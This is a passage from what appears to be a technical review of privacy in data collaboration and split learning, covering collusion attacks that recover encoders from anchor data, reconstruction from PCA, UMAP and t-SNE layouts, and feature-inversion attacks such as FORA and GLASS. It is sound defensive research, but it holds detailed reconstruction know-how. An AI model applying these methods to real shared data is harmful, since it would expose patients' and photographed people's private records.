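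Now suppose each hospital has a patient with the record (3, 4). Hospital 1 uploads (−3, 5) and hospital 2 uploads (2, −4). When the analyst moves hospital 2's upload the same way as its triangle, (2, −4) becomes (−3, 5). Patients with identical records then have identical representations, and the analyst still doesn't know the anchors or either hospital's transform.

The alignment recovers most of the benefit of pooling raw data. On an artificial problem with three classes and three participants, Imakura and Sakurai got 79.8 per cent accuracy when participants trained alone, 91.3 per cent with data collaboration and 92.3 per cent with pooled raw data. The scheme also sends less data than federated learning. Nosaka and colleagues calculated the traffic for 100 hospitals with 1,000 records each and a large image model. The messages total about 10.4 gigabytes, nearly all of it copies of the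 finished model, while a single round of federated learning would take about 20 gigabytes.

### The argument for two layers of protection

Imakura and colleagues argue that the scheme protects records with a "double privacy layer". The first layer is the secrecy of each institution's encoder, F_i. The analyst has the encoded anchors but not the anchors themselves, so it has outputs of F_i without the matching inputs. The institutions know the anchors but do not receive each other's representations. The second layer is dimensionality reduction, since someone who steals F_i still lacks the part of each record that F_i discarded.

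The secrecy argument depends on two conditions that Imakura and colleagues place on the encoder. The first is that nobody can obtain the private data without both the representations and the encoder, or a good approximation to it. The second is that nobody can infer the encoder without both its inputs and its outputs. If both conditions hold, an analyst without the anchors learns nothing. But these conditions are most of what needs proving, because independent component analysis and the matching of principal components can each sometimes reveal a secret matrix without known input-output pairs. Imakura and Sakurai had also limited the claim by not considering the privacy of the dataset's statistics.

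The claim about other participants has a similar gap. Each participant receives the trained model and its own alignment matrix, which both depend on everyone's data. Imakura and colleagues argue that if at least two participants stay honest, the rest cannot separate the honest participants' contributions. That may prevent an exact calculation, but a trained model can still leak individual training records, as the attacks surveyed by Wen and colleagues show.

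Both the 2020 proposal and the 2021 analysis rule out collusion between the analyst and a participant when they claim that nobody can infer the records. Imakura and colleagues accept that such a pair could work out the encoder, which leaves only dimensionality reduction. In their own test with a stolen encoder, the worst-protected digit came back almost perfectly. They suggest that participants withhold the records an attacker could copy best, and they measured what this costs when ten participants start with 100 digits each:

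| Withhold images the attacker could copy with an error below | Images left per participant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 100 | 92.8% |
| 10% | 77 | 91.7% |
| 30% | 39 | 88.7% |
| 50% | 16 | 81.4% |

Participants who trained alone on all 100 of their images scored 75.5 per cent, so collaboration was still worthwhile under the strictest limit. But the limit applies only to the attack in this test, and an attacker who knew more about what digits look like would get below it.

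Nosaka and colleagues repeat the argument that a smaller representation makes reconstruction harder. They print projected faces, which look like static because the viewer has not inverted the projection.

### What the anchors give away

A colluding participant can hand A to the analyst, who already has B_i from every participant. Each anchor and its representation form a known pair, so if A has full column rank, least squares gives the encoder exactly:

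F_i = A⁺B_i

This attack is the ordinary estimate from known pairs. The protocol supplies enough pairs because alignment works well only with many varied anchors. In their accuracy tests on 784-pixel images of digits, Imakura and colleagues used 2,000 random anchors, more than twice as many as the attack needs. With a nonlinear encoder, the colluders could train a decoder on the same pairs, so Suetake and colleagues withhold the anchors from the analyst.

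The analyst may not need a colluder. Participants sometimes generate the anchors from a shared random seed, and anyone who learns the seed can regenerate them. If the participants draw the anchors from a public database, the analyst might find out which records they used. Someone who intercepts unencrypted messages between the participants, and between them and the analyst, also gets both A and B_i.

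When the encoder reduces the number of dimensions, the colluders recover the part of each record that it kept. When it only rotates and shifts, they recover everything. Nosaka and colleagues proved this in August 2026. Write participant i's encoder as

y = xO_i + ψ_i

where O_i is an orthogonal matrix and ψ_i is the shift. Let Ā be the anchor matrix after subtracting the mean of each column. The theorem states that if Ā has rank d, anyone who holds A and the noise-free B_i can recover O_i and ψ_i exactly. This requires at least d + 1 anchors.

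The proof starts by subtracting the column means from B_i, which removes the shift and leaves B̄_i = ĀO_i, so O_i = Ā⁺B̄_i. If a and b_i are the average rows of A and B_i, the shift is ψ_i = b_i − aO_i. The attacker then recovers each record as x = (y − ψ_i)O_iᵀ.

In the example, hospital 2 colludes and tells the analyst that the anchors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Hospital 1 sent their representations as (1, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 2). The first anchor is the origin, so its representation is the shift, (1, 2). Subtracting the shift from the other two shows that (1, 0) turns into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0), a rotation by 90 degrees. To recover the record behind the upload (−3, 5), the analyst subtracts (1, 2) to get (−4, 3). That is 3 × (0, 1) + 4 × (−1, 0), so the record is (3, 4).

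The anchors must not all lie on one line. If they had been (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the analyst could not have told the rotation from a reflection, and the record could have been either (3, 4) or its mirror image, (3, −4). An honest analyst would have had the same difficulty aligning the two hospitals, because alignment also requires fixing every direction. Nosaka and colleagues prove that under the same rank condition, alignment produces exactly the data that the participants would have sent if they had used a shared transform. Accuracy and exposure to a colluder are therefore the same as with a shared transform.

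A colluding hospital can expose another's patients without disclosing the anchors. After alignment, hospital 2's records are in hospital 1's coordinates, so hospital 1 only has to reveal its own rotation and shift. The analyst could also work out that transform if enough of hospital 1's original records leaked. One careless participant can therefore undo the protection of all the others, which the separate matrices for each device were supposed to prevent.

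### Shuffled rows and erased encoders

Some versions of data collaboration try to ensure that no encoder remains to be stolen. *Non-readily identifiable data collaboration analysis for multiple datasets including personal information* (Imakura, Sakurai and colleagues, 2022) starts from privacy laws in the European Union, California and Japan, which count data as personal if someone can link it to a person, even indirectly. A hospital that keeps its encoder can encode a patient's file again and look for the matching row in the upload, even if the rows have been shuffled.

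In their solution, each hospital multiplies its reduced data by a fresh random matrix, shuffles the rows and labels together, and deletes both the encoder and the record of the shuffle before uploading. The hospital can no longer encode new patients, so the analyst sends back predicted labels for the anchors. The hospital trains its own model on the anchors and these labels, then applies it directly to raw records. In a test with eight simulated hospitals of ten patients each, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 9 percentage points higher than when each hospital trained alone. It was 10 points higher with standard data collaboration and 12 points higher with pooled raw data.

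The shuffle is meant to hide whose row is whose, but even this can fail, as it does in the data that Imakura and colleagues print for one of their simulated hospitals. They reduce sex, age, weight and smoking status to three numbers per patient and report that no reduced column has a correlation above 0.4 with any original column. But when the rows are matched by patient, the first reduced column has a correlation of −0.999 with weight. Anyone who knows the ten weights could sort them and the first column, then pair them off. This would misplace only two patients, who weigh 181 and 183 and appear in the wrong order, and perhaps two others who weigh the same. The reported figure seems to come from comparing the shuffled rows with the patients in their original order, which gives 0.39 for these two columns. The first column tracks weight so closely because PCA follows whichever column varies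 most, and weight varies far more than the other three. Rescaling the columns first would probably have made the match much weaker.

Colluders can still recover the contents of the rows after the encoder is erased, because the encoded anchors remain on the analyst's computer and A⁺B_i gives the deleted encoder. Imakura and colleagues concede that the analyst could rebuild it with help from the hospital that made it, but any participant could help, since they all have the same anchors. The colluders would get the records in shuffled order, but a row with an age, a sex and a weight may be enough to find the person in another database. Imakura and colleagues leave it to a separate examination to determine whether the scheme satisfies the privacy laws.

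The hospitals' choice of anchors can also expose private records. A model trained on anchors works better if they resemble real patients, so each hospital shares a simplified version of its own table with a small random change to every entry. If the simplification keeps most of the detail, the other hospitals receive near-copies of the private records without needing to attack anything.

### Noise on the private records

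Yamashiro, Omote and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Application of Differential Privacy to Data Collaboration*, acknowledge that plain data collaboration does not guarantee privacy. They add differential privacy with a PCA-based method and report accuracy comparable to that of differentially private federated learning. According to Nosaka and colleagues, participants in this approach add calibrated noise to the representations of their private records but not to the encoded anchors, so that alignment still works.

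The collusion attack also still works when the anchors are clean. Suppose hospital 1 adds the noise (0.4, −0.3) to its upload, which becomes (−2.6, 4.7). The colluders recover the rotation and shift from the anchors as before. They then get (2.7, 3.6) in place of (3, 4), an error of 0.5, equal to the length of the noise. In general, they obtain the original records plus rotated noise of the same size, so the secret transform adds no protection beyond the noise.

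If the noise is large enough for differential privacy, the privacy guarantee holds even under collusion, but it must also cover the encoder. A hospital that computes its encoder from its own patients' records releases information about them through the encoded anchors, and adding noise to the patients' rows does not hide this information. An encoder drawn at random, or one computed by a differentially private form of PCA, avoids the problem.

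### Noise on the anchors

Nosaka and colleagues put the noise on the anchors instead. Each participant uploads its private representations without noise and sends

B_i = AO_i + 1ψ_i + vW_i

where 1 is a column of ones that adds the shift to every row, W_i contains independent standard Gaussian numbers, and v sets the amount of noise. The colluders still know A, but now they can only estimate the transform.

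In the example, suppose hospital 1's three encoded anchors arrive as (1.1, 1.9), (0.9, 3.2) and (0.2, 2.1). The best-fitting rotation is about 96 degrees, and the best-fitting shift is about (1.10, 2.10). With these estimates, the upload (−3, 5) gives a record of about (3.29, 3.79). The error would be larger for a patient farther from the anchors, because a slightly wrong angle moves distant points more.

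The honest analyst has to cope with the same noise and does not know the anchors. It has several distorted copies of an object it has never seen. It therefore looks for a template C, and for a rotation R_i and a shift τ_i for each participant, that minimise

Σ_i ‖C − (B_i − 1τ_i)R_i‖²

Statisticians call this the generalised orthogonal Procrustes problem. The best shifts are the averages of each participant's encoded anchors, and the best template is the average of the aligned copies. Only the rotations remain to be found. Nosaka and colleagues estimate the rotations by collecting the products B̄_iᵀB̄_j for all pairs of participants into one matrix. They take its leading eigenvectors, split them into one block per participant, and replace each block with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

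A colluder has an easier task than the analyst because it can compare the noisy copy with the clean anchors. Its estimate of a participant's rotation should normally be at least as good as the analyst's alignment. The method can therefore help only if the model tolerates more error than the colluder does. That is plausible when the model detects something coarse, such as a smile, and the colluder wants to identify the face, but less plausible when the model's task depends on the same fine detail as identification.

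### Tests on faces

Nosaka and colleagues compared the two places to add noise on CelebA and VGGFace2, two collections of face photographs labelled by identity. They reduced each image to 400 numbers with a public matrix they had computed from 10,000 photographs of other people. Each participant received the photographs of 100 people, and the main test had ten participants. The analyst trained a small neural network to predict whether a person was smiling and tested it on people not in the training data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on smiling and non-smiling faces, is 50 per cent for random guessing.

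The analyst and one participant acted as the attackers and tried to reconstruct another participant's face images. Nosaka and colleagues scored the reconstructions by identity linkage, the line-up test in which guessing gives 10 per cent. With one shared transform and no noise, linkage was 55.7 per cent on CelebA, and the smile model had a balanced accuracy of 83.95 per cent. On VGGFace2, linkage was 60.2 per cent and balanced accuracy was 80.49 per cent.

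Nosaka and colleagues then varied the noise and sorted the runs by linkage rate, with 20 runs in each band for each method. This let them compare accuracy at similar levels of leakage. In the lowest band, below 15 per cent linkage, noise on the anchors gave 71.15 per cent accuracy on CelebA and noise on the private records gave 63.75 per cent. The table lists how many points of accuracy participants gain by putting the noise on the anchors:

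| Identity linkage | CelebA | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| below 15% | +7.40 | +5.03 |
| 15–25% | +8.65 | +1.86 |
| 25–35% | +2.67 | +0.55 |
| 35–45% | +1.33 | −0.01 |
| 45% and above | +0.29 | −0.44 |

Adding noise to the anchors is clearly the better choice when participants want low linkage, and the choice hardly matters when they accept more. But at the lowest linkage, noisy anchors are only slightly better than no alignment. Accuracy with separate transforms and no anchors was 69.06 per cent on CelebA and 72.90 per cent on VGGFace2, against 71.15 and 73.65 per cent with noisy anchors. Nosaka and colleagues did not attack the version without anchors, but a colluder would have no anchors to disclose. The benefit on CelebA is larger in the 15 to 25 per cent linkage band, where noisy anchors reached 79.22 per cent accuracy, about ten points more than no alignment.

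Noisy anchors also look better in larger collaborations. When the number of participants rose from 2 to 50, accuracy rose by 8.84 to 9.71 points on CelebA and by 4.05 to 6.16 points on VGGFace2 in the bands with at least 15 per cent linkage. In the highest band, it reached 88.20 and 82.24 per cent, close to the result with a shared transform. Accuracy with unaligned data fell as participants were added, to 61.18 and 67.65 per cent with 50. At the lowest linkage, extra participants did not improve accuracy with noisy anchors. With 50, it was 70.31 and 73.24 per cent, slightly below the figures for ten but still well above those for unaligned data.

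How much these linkage rates mean depends on how good the attack was. The main attack looks for the orthogonal matrix that best maps the clean anchors to the noisy ones. In a supplement, Nosaka and colleagues compare it with two others over 500 random noise levels:

| Attack | Average linkage, CelebA | Average linkage, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting orthogonal matrix | 19.79% | 16.66% |
| Least squares, with any matrix allowed | 16.48% | 15.15% |
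| Colluder's own transform combined with the analyst's alignment | 16.78% | 15.21% |

Without noise, all three attacks recover the transform and have the same linkage rates. With noise, requiring the estimated matrix to be orthogonal removes some of the error. This advantage is greatest when the noise is small, and all three linkage rates approach 10 per cent as it grows. The noise soon becomes large compared with the entries of the anchor matrix. Each column has length one and 1,600 entries, so a typical entry is about 0.025. Nosaka and colleagues tried noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.08. At 0.05, the error in the least-squares estimate is already as large as the rotation matrix.

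The main attack was the sole winner in 367 of the 500 trials on CelebA but in only 263 on VGGFace2. An attacker who combined the three attacks might do somewhat better than with any one alone. Nosaka and colleagues kept the same division of people among participants, the same colluder and the same victim throughout, so the spread in their results reflects only the random noise. They leave adaptive attacks, multiple colluders and participants who break the protocol for future work.

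They also point out that noise on the anchors cannot provide differential privacy for individual records, because it leaves the distances between a participant's records exact. An attacker who knows a few of the victim's photographs could find them in the upload by matching distances, as with any rotated table, and use them to correct the estimated rotation. The colluder also has photographs of 100 people from the same population, which might be enough to match the main directions of variation. None of the three attacks uses known photographs or the population sample, and the noisy anchors would provide a good starting guess for either approach.

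Repeated uploads weaken the protection too. If a participant uploads again with the same rotation and fresh noise on the anchors, the colluders can average the two copies and reduce the noise by about 30 per cent. A new rotation prevents this only if the records are also new. If enough of the same records appear in both uploads, the colluders can use the unchanged distances between those records to work out how the two rotations are related, then align the anchors and average them.

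## Whether PCA, UMAP and other reduction methods resist reconstruction

Colluders who hold enough anchors can recover a linear encoder exactly, so a participant might prefer a nonlinear reduction method, which no single matrix can reverse. Two comparative studies found that PCA leaks a great deal, while UMAP and other methods that start from random positions leak little. However, both studies used fairly weak attacks, and researchers in data visualisation have reconstructed recognisable images from UMAP and t-SNE with stronger attacks.

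### What each method keeps

*PCA* keeps the directions in which the records vary most and discards the rest. It produces a matrix that the participant can apply to any new record.

*Kernel PCA* does the same with similarities in place of the original columns. A common measure of similarity is exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Leaving out a centring step, coordinate m of a record x is

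y_m = Σ_i a_im exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²)

where the x_i are the participant's own records and the a_im are weights. This captures curved patterns that PCA misses, and it works for new records too. But the formula contains the participant's records, so anyone who steals the encoder gets the records with it.

*Isomap* keeps distances along the surface on which the data lie. For two points on opposite sides of a ball, this is the distance around the ball, not through it. The method links each record to its nearest neighbours, measures the shortest path along the links between every two records, and looks for positions in fewer dimensions that match these path lengths. Basic Isomap positions only the records it started with, but extensions can add new ones.

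*t-SNE* mainly keeps track of which records are neighbours. It converts distances into probabilities p_ij, which are high when records i and j are close. It then scatters the points at random, usually in two dimensions, and moves them to minimise

Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

where q_ij is the corresponding probability for the new positions. Separating two neighbours adds a lot to this sum and putting two strangers together adds little, so the distance between far-apart clusters means almost nothing. The result is a list of positions, or layout, with no formula for placing another record.

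UMAP works much like t-SNE but considers only a set number of nearest neighbours. According to *UMAP* (2018), which introduced the method, it arguably preserves more global structure than t-SNE and can reduce data to any number of dimensions. The standard software can also add a record to a finished layout by placing it near its neighbours and then adjusting its position.

A method without a fixed map is hard to use in data collaboration, where a hospital has to encode its patients, the anchors and later arrivals in the same way. Participants can't easily build one layout together either. *Federated t-SNE and UMAP for Distributed Data Visualization* (2024) points out that the standard algorithms need the similarity between every pair of records, so the participants would have to pool their data.

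An attacker has no encoder to query with public records, but can still learn a map from the layout back to the records. Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021), in *UnProjection*, trained a decoder that returns a record for any position in a layout, including the empty spaces between points.

### Ten participants and 300 leaked anchors

In May 2026, Suetake and colleagues compared PCA, Kernel PCA and UMAP as encoders for data collaboration. Ten participants each had 100 training images, either handwritten digits from MNIST or clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The participants shared 1,000 real images as anchors, 100 from each class, and reduced every image from 784 pixels to 4, 16 or 64 numbers.

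The attacker was an analyst who had obtained 300 of the anchors, all from three classes: the digits 0, 1 and 2, or T-shirts, trousers and pullovers. With these and their representations, the analyst tried to reconstruct images from the other seven classes. Suetake and colleagues tested three attacks:

- a linear regression from representations to images
- a small neural network trained to do the same
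- an estimate of the encoder as a matrix, followed by its pseudoinverse.

A separate classifier then labelled 350 reconstructions, 50 from each unseen class. The table gives the share it labelled correctly for the best of the three attacks, averaged over 30 runs. Task accuracy is how often the classifiers trained on the aligned representations were right.

| Data and method | Task accuracy, 4 dimensions | Reconstructions labelled correctly, 4 dimensions | Task accuracy, 64 dimensions | Reconstructions labelled correctly, 64 dimensions |
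|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PCA | 39.4% | 26.7% | 85.9% | 83.4% |
| MNIST, Kernel PCA | 32.9% | 18.8% | 75.3% | 68.4% |
| MNIST, UMAP | 45.7% | 14.3% | 59.8% | 15.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PCA | 57.3% | 21.1% | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Kernel PCA | 48.9% | 14.2% | 71.7% | 45.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, UMAP | 52.7% | 15.1% | 61.7% | 18.9% |

The number of dimensions matters about as much as the method. With 16 dimensions, PCA reached a task accuracy of 82.4 per cent on MNIST, and the classifier labelled 63.2 per cent of the reconstructions correctly. Increasing the dimensions to 64 raised task accuracy by only 3.5 points, but raised the share of correctly labelled reconstructions by 20 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the same increase added 1.1 points to task accuracy and 13 points to the share of correctly labelled reconstructions.

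A participant who chooses a nonlinear method without considering the number of dimensions can end up worse off. On MNIST, PCA with 16 dimensions was more accurate than Kernel PCA with 64, and records were harder to reconstruct from it. On Fashion-MNIST, Kernel PCA with 16 dimensions protected records better than PCA, with a reconstruction rate of 32.6 per cent against 55.7 per cent. Its task accuracy was 68.4 per cent, 2.5 points below PCA's.

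At 64 dimensions, UMAP had the lowest reconstruction rate on both datasets, but its task accuracy was 26 points lower than PCA's on MNIST and 10 points lower on Fashion-MNIST. In a separate test, Suetake and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on 200 raw images, the combined data of two participants. It reached 68.0 per cent on MNIST and 65.6 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, so ten participants who used UMAP got a less accurate model than two who pooled their raw images.

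Part of this loss comes from the alignment, because UMAP distorts each participant's data differently and a single matrix cannot correct for that. Suetake and colleagues designed a nonlinear alignment to correct for it, which also uses the anchors' labels. The table shows its results. For UMAP with 16 dimensions on MNIST, it raised task accuracy from 51.2 per cent with linear alignment to 59.4 per cent.

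The loss of accuracy from using UMAP also varies with the task. For locating CT slices along the body, the average error was 13.02 when participants trained alone, 12.05 at best with UMAP, 8.91 with PCA and 6.41 with pooled raw data. Collaborating through UMAP therefore gave little benefit. For estimating a phone's position inside a building, UMAP reduced the error from 28.54 to 22.85, while PCA reduced it to 18.04.

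### How much the low scores for UMAP prove

The attack on UMAP did no better than chance on MNIST, where always guessing the same one of the seven unseen classes would score 14.3 per cent. With four dimensions, the attack scored 14.3 per cent with no measurable variation over the 30 runs, presumably because the classifier labelled every reconstruction as the same digit.

The representations still contained information about the class, since classifiers trained on them at 64 dimensions recognised the digit 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The attack probably failed because UMAP tends to separate the classes and the attacker had examples from only three of them. A 7 lands in a region where the decoder had no training images. PCA applies the same matrix to every digit, so what an attacker learns from a 0 helps with a 7.

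A colluding participant would not have this difficulty, since every participant has all 1,000 anchors, from all ten classes. Suetake and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst could obtain the full set in the worst case, but they tested only the partial leak. They also trained the neural network on only 240 pairs, with the other 60 set aside to decide when to stop training. It was the best attack in only one of the 18 combinations of dataset, method and number of dimensions.

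Label match is also an odd measure of privacy in this protocol, because participants send the analyst the labels of their private records. An analyst who knew what a typical 7 looks like could return that picture for every record labelled 7 and score close to 100 per cent without using the representations. A reconstruction can also match the label without recovering the record. In hospital data, for example, it might resemble a typical diabetic patient rather than a particular one. Suetake and colleagues note that their reconstructed clothes tended to keep the pattern of the category but lose the details of the item.

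### An attacker who lacks one record

Lumbut and Ponnoprat gave the attacker far more information. They reduced each image to two numbers, as for a scatter plot, and assumed the attacker had the whole layout and every original image except one. Besides PCA, Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP, they tested multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to preserve the distances between records, and sparse random projection, which multiplies records by a random matrix of mostly zeros.

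The attacker adds a public image to the known ones, reruns the reduction method and records the position of every point. Repeating this with 4,000 public images produces 4,000 layouts, each paired with the added image. The attacker trains a neural network on these pairs to predict the added image from the layout, then applies it to the published layout to reconstruct the missing image. The network processes the missing image's position in a separate branch so that the other positions don't obscure it.

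With 199 known digits from MNIST, the average squared error per pixel was:

| Method | Error | Starts from random values |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.037 | no |
| Isomap | 0.055 | no |
| MDS | 0.074 | yes |
| t-SNE | 0.074 | yes |
| UMAP | 0.079 | yes |
| Sparse random projection | 0.082 | yes |

The reconstructions from PCA and Isomap closely resembled the originals in the examples shown. On chest X-rays shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, PCA was again the easiest method to attack, Isomap was usually the second easiest, and sparse random projection was the hardest. All the X-ray reconstructions were poorer than those of digits. They still somewhat resembled the originals, but chest X-rays look much alike at that size.

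Lumbut and Ponnoprat attribute the difference to randomness. PCA and Isomap return the same layout every time they run on the same data, and changing one record changes the layout only slightly. The attacker can therefore use both the missing image's own position and the small shifts it causes in the positions of the other images. The other four methods can produce a completely different layout on each run, which makes reconstruction much harder for the network. Lumbut and Ponnoprat therefore recommend randomised methods to people who publish layouts of sensitive data.

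They also tried adding random noise to the images before reduction. With a lot of noise, the reconstructions from PCA and Isomap became unrecognisable. Those from the randomised methods still looked somewhat like digits, but not much like the right ones. This resemblance does not necessarily mean the network had learned anything about the target, because it may produce a digit from any input.

The noise test was not very demanding. Even the smallest noise had a standard deviation of 2. The reported errors suggest that pixels run from 0 to 1, in which case that is twice a pixel's full range. Lumbut and Ponnoprat did not measure whether the resulting plots were still useful, and their attacker had trained only on clean images.

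*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) describes an attack that uses published t-SNE plots to infer details of the machine-learning model behind them. Adding noise to the coordinates and hiding some of the values each worked as a defence until the attacker trained on plots with the same protection. The attack then worked about as well as on unprotected plots.

### Lost information, unknown randomness and weak attacks

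A reconstruction can fail because the representation lacks the necessary information, because the attacker doesn't know the random choices used to make it, or because the attack is poor. Only the first reason gives lasting protection against an attacker who has some original records paired with their representations.

The reconstruction errors in Lumbut and Ponnoprat's study suggest that the attack was poor. An attacker who ignored the layout and always guessed the average MNIST digit would have an error of about 0.067, which is lower than the attack's error for any of the four randomised methods. For some methods, the attack got worse as the number of known images rose to 499 or 999. Lumbut and Ponnoprat explain that each extra image gives the network two more inputs, while the number of training examples stays the same. A sensible attacker would therefore leave some of the images out. The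 choice of network also mattered for PCA, where an older design had an error of 0.056 on the same task, about 1.5 times the new design's error.

Sparse random projection shows how the three causes can overlap. The method uses one matrix for all records, so an attacker with 999 known digits could estimate that matrix by least squares, apart from the entries for pixels that are nearly always black. The network's training, however, used a new random matrix for every example. Yet knowing the matrix would hardly help, because the projection discards nearly all of the image. In the version that Lumbut and Ponnoprat describe, each of the two output numbers depends on one of the 784 pixels on average, and has a 37 per cent chance of depending on none.

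An attacker who knows some of the records in a published t-SNE or UMAP layout can avoid the randomness by training a decoder on those records and their positions. The same random choices produced the target's position, so the attacker doesn't need to rerun either method. Because both methods try to keep neighbours together, even a blend of the known records nearest the target should give a reasonable first guess.

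Espadoto and colleagues trained decoders of this kind to help people explore scatter plots. They concentrated on t-SNE because earlier work had found it the hardest of nine methods for a neural network to imitate. They trained their network on some of the points in a layout and tested it on others. The lowest mean absolute error per pixel on MNIST was 0.062, compared with about 0.13 for an all-black image. The reconstructed digits and clothes were blurrier than the originals but easy to recognise.

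These decoders had between 5,250 and 42,000 known pairs, far more than most attackers could expect to get. Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026), in *LCIP*, used 5,000 pairs and tested four types of decoder on both t-SNE and UMAP. The four had similar errors, which suggests that the layouts limited the results more than the choice of decoder did. *DeepView* (2019) derives an approximate inverse specifically for UMAP. *Evaluating Autoencoders for Parametric and Invertible Multidimensional Projections* (2025) found that plain feed-forward networks generally reconstruct t-SNE data more accurately than autoencoders, which learn to compress and restore records at the same time.

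Wang and colleagues also investigated what a two-dimensional layout loses by training a second network to summarise, in 16 extra numbers per image, whatever the position did not reveal. With t-SNE on MNIST, changing the position changed which digit appeared, and changing the 16 numbers changed the handwriting. For pictures of animals, the position determined the kind of animal and the extra numbers determined its pose. On digits and clothes, a decoder given both had a lower error than any given only the position. An attacker with only the layout can therefore expect to learn which digit someone wrote, but not what their handwriting looks like.

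Some individual detail may still survive. Wang and colleagues asked 15 people to match ten reconstructed animal faces to the ten originals. They were right 44.7 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 10 per cent, and everyone matched two of the faces correctly. The originals were drawn at random from 14,336 images, 5,000 of which had been used to train the decoder, so a few of the ten were probably training images. That would make the result look better than a real attack. In another task, people could not reliably tell generated faces from real ones. The decoder produces convincing faces even when they show the wrong animal, so a sharp picture could easily mislead an attacker.

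These decoders all worked from two numbers per image. A smooth decoder with two inputs can produce only a two-dimensional surface of images, however well it is trained, and most real images lie off that surface. UMAP with 64 dimensions does not have this limit. Its task accuracy in the study by Suetake and colleagues barely rose between 16 and 64 dimensions, so the extra dimensions seem to add little information about the class, but they could still carry details of the individual image. Suetake and colleagues leave stronger attacks for future work. The obvious one is a decoder trained on all 1,000 anchors, which would probably get the class right much more often than 15 per cent of the time.

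A nonlinear encoder does not necessarily protect better against an attacker without known pairs either. The secret neural encoder in *Decoy* leaked about as much as a random linear projection. Its output still reflected the average level of each time series, such as a building's electricity use over a day. An encoder that hid differences in this average would be less useful for prediction.

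## Image features sent to a server that follows the protocol

In split inference, the first layers of a neural network serve as the encoder, and they usually send the server far more than the few dozen numbers per image that PCA or UMAP would leave. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the first of four stages produces about five times as many numbers as the image contains, and the last produces two-thirds as many. These numbers, called *features*, form a grid in which each position describes roughly the corresponding part of the image.

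Many layers also replace negative results with zero, which discards information. A layer with enough features can still preserve what is needed to recover its input. Suppose a layer computes a + b, a − b and b − a from two pixels, a and b, and sets negative results to zero. If a is 7 and b is 4, the features are 11, 3 and 0, and the server can work out both pixels. If the layer computed only a + b and b − a, the features would be 11 and 0, which fit any two pixels that add up to 11 as long as a is at least as large as b.

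In all the attacks described here, the server follows the protocol. It may know the encoder, have only query access to it, or see only the features. A server that manipulates training can make the client's features easier to invert, but clients are more likely to notice.

### Searching with a known encoder

A server that knows the encoder f can search for an image whose features match the features z it received, with a penalty R that discourages unnatural-looking images. It starts from random pixels, computes their features, works out how changing each pixel would affect the mismatch, adjusts the pixels slightly and repeats this thousands of times. The server could realistically know the encoder because large models increasingly use publicly available image encoders without changing them, as Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) point out in *DRAG*.

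In a 2019 version of the search, R penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels. A 2021 version used a second neural network to produce the candidate image and adjusted that network's weights instead of the pixels. Networks of this kind produce natural-looking images more readily than noise, so the network's design has much of the same effect as R.

### Training a decoder on queries

A server that can query the encoder but doesn't know its weights or design can feed it public images, collect their features and train a decoder to reconstruct the images from those features. Once trained, the decoder can reconstruct each new image from its features in a single pass, whereas a search has to start again for every image.

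Lei and colleagues trained such a decoder on half of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. They used it to attack CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures. When the client sent the server what CLIP's first layer takes as input, the reconstructed images were almost perfect. Reconstructions from deeper layers were blurred, as the averages that such decoders return usually are.

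### Imitating an encoder that the server cannot query

In split learning, the client may keep its part of the network private, and that part changes with every training step. The server then has no images paired with their features and no way to create such pairs. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) describes an attack for this situation, the feature-oriented reconstruction attack (FORA), which requires only public images similar to the client's.

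While training proceeds as usual, the server trains a substitute encoder, f̂, on the public images, a, and tries to make its features resemble the client's. Another network, the discriminator C, learns to tell the two sets of features apart. It minimises

log(1 − C(z)) + log C(f̂(a))

which rewards it for giving high values to the client's features and low values to the substitute's. The substitute minimises

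log(1 − C(f̂(a))) + ‖φ(f̂(a)) − φ(z)‖

The logarithm falls when the discriminator classifies the substitute's features as the client's. The distance compares the two sets of features after a nonlinear transform, φ, and shrinks as their distributions become more alike. After training, the server trains a decoder on the pairs f̂(a) and a, then applies it to the features it saved from the client's final round.

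Even if the substitute encoder's features have a similar distribution to the client's, it could assign them to the wrong images, much as independent component analysis can recover columns in the wrong order. In practice the two encoders agreed fairly well. At the second of four cut layers, the cosine similarity between their features was 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.78 on the CelebA faces, where 1 means the features point in the same direction.

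On CIFAR-10, FORA's PSNR was 25.9 dB at the first cut layer, 22.2 at the second, 18.9 at the third and 10.5 at the fourth, where the attack had essentially failed. At the first three layers, it beat an earlier attack whose server had 5 per cent of the private training data. Faces were harder to reconstruct, with 17.7 dB at the first cut and 13.0 at the fourth.

### What an image generator adds

At deep layers a search can end on a pattern that matches the features but looks like nothing in particular. An image generator, trained on a large public collection, can restrict the search to realistic pictures. It turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The server then searches for a code u that minimises

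‖f(G(u)) − z‖²

where G is the generator. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GAN You See Me?*, introduced this approach to split inference with an attack called GLASS. It uses StyleGAN, a family of generators best known for faces, and adds penalties that keep the code within its normal range and the image smooth. GLASS first searches over a single code for the whole image, then over separate codes that control coarse and fine features.

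Li and colleagues tested GLASS on 40 CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels. The client ran the first part of a network trained to classify faces as attractive or not. The network was ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. No one in the private photographs appeared in the generator's training set. A lower LPIPS means that a reconstruction looks closer to the original. At the network's third block, GLASS scored 0.140, compared with 0.298 for the 2021 search.

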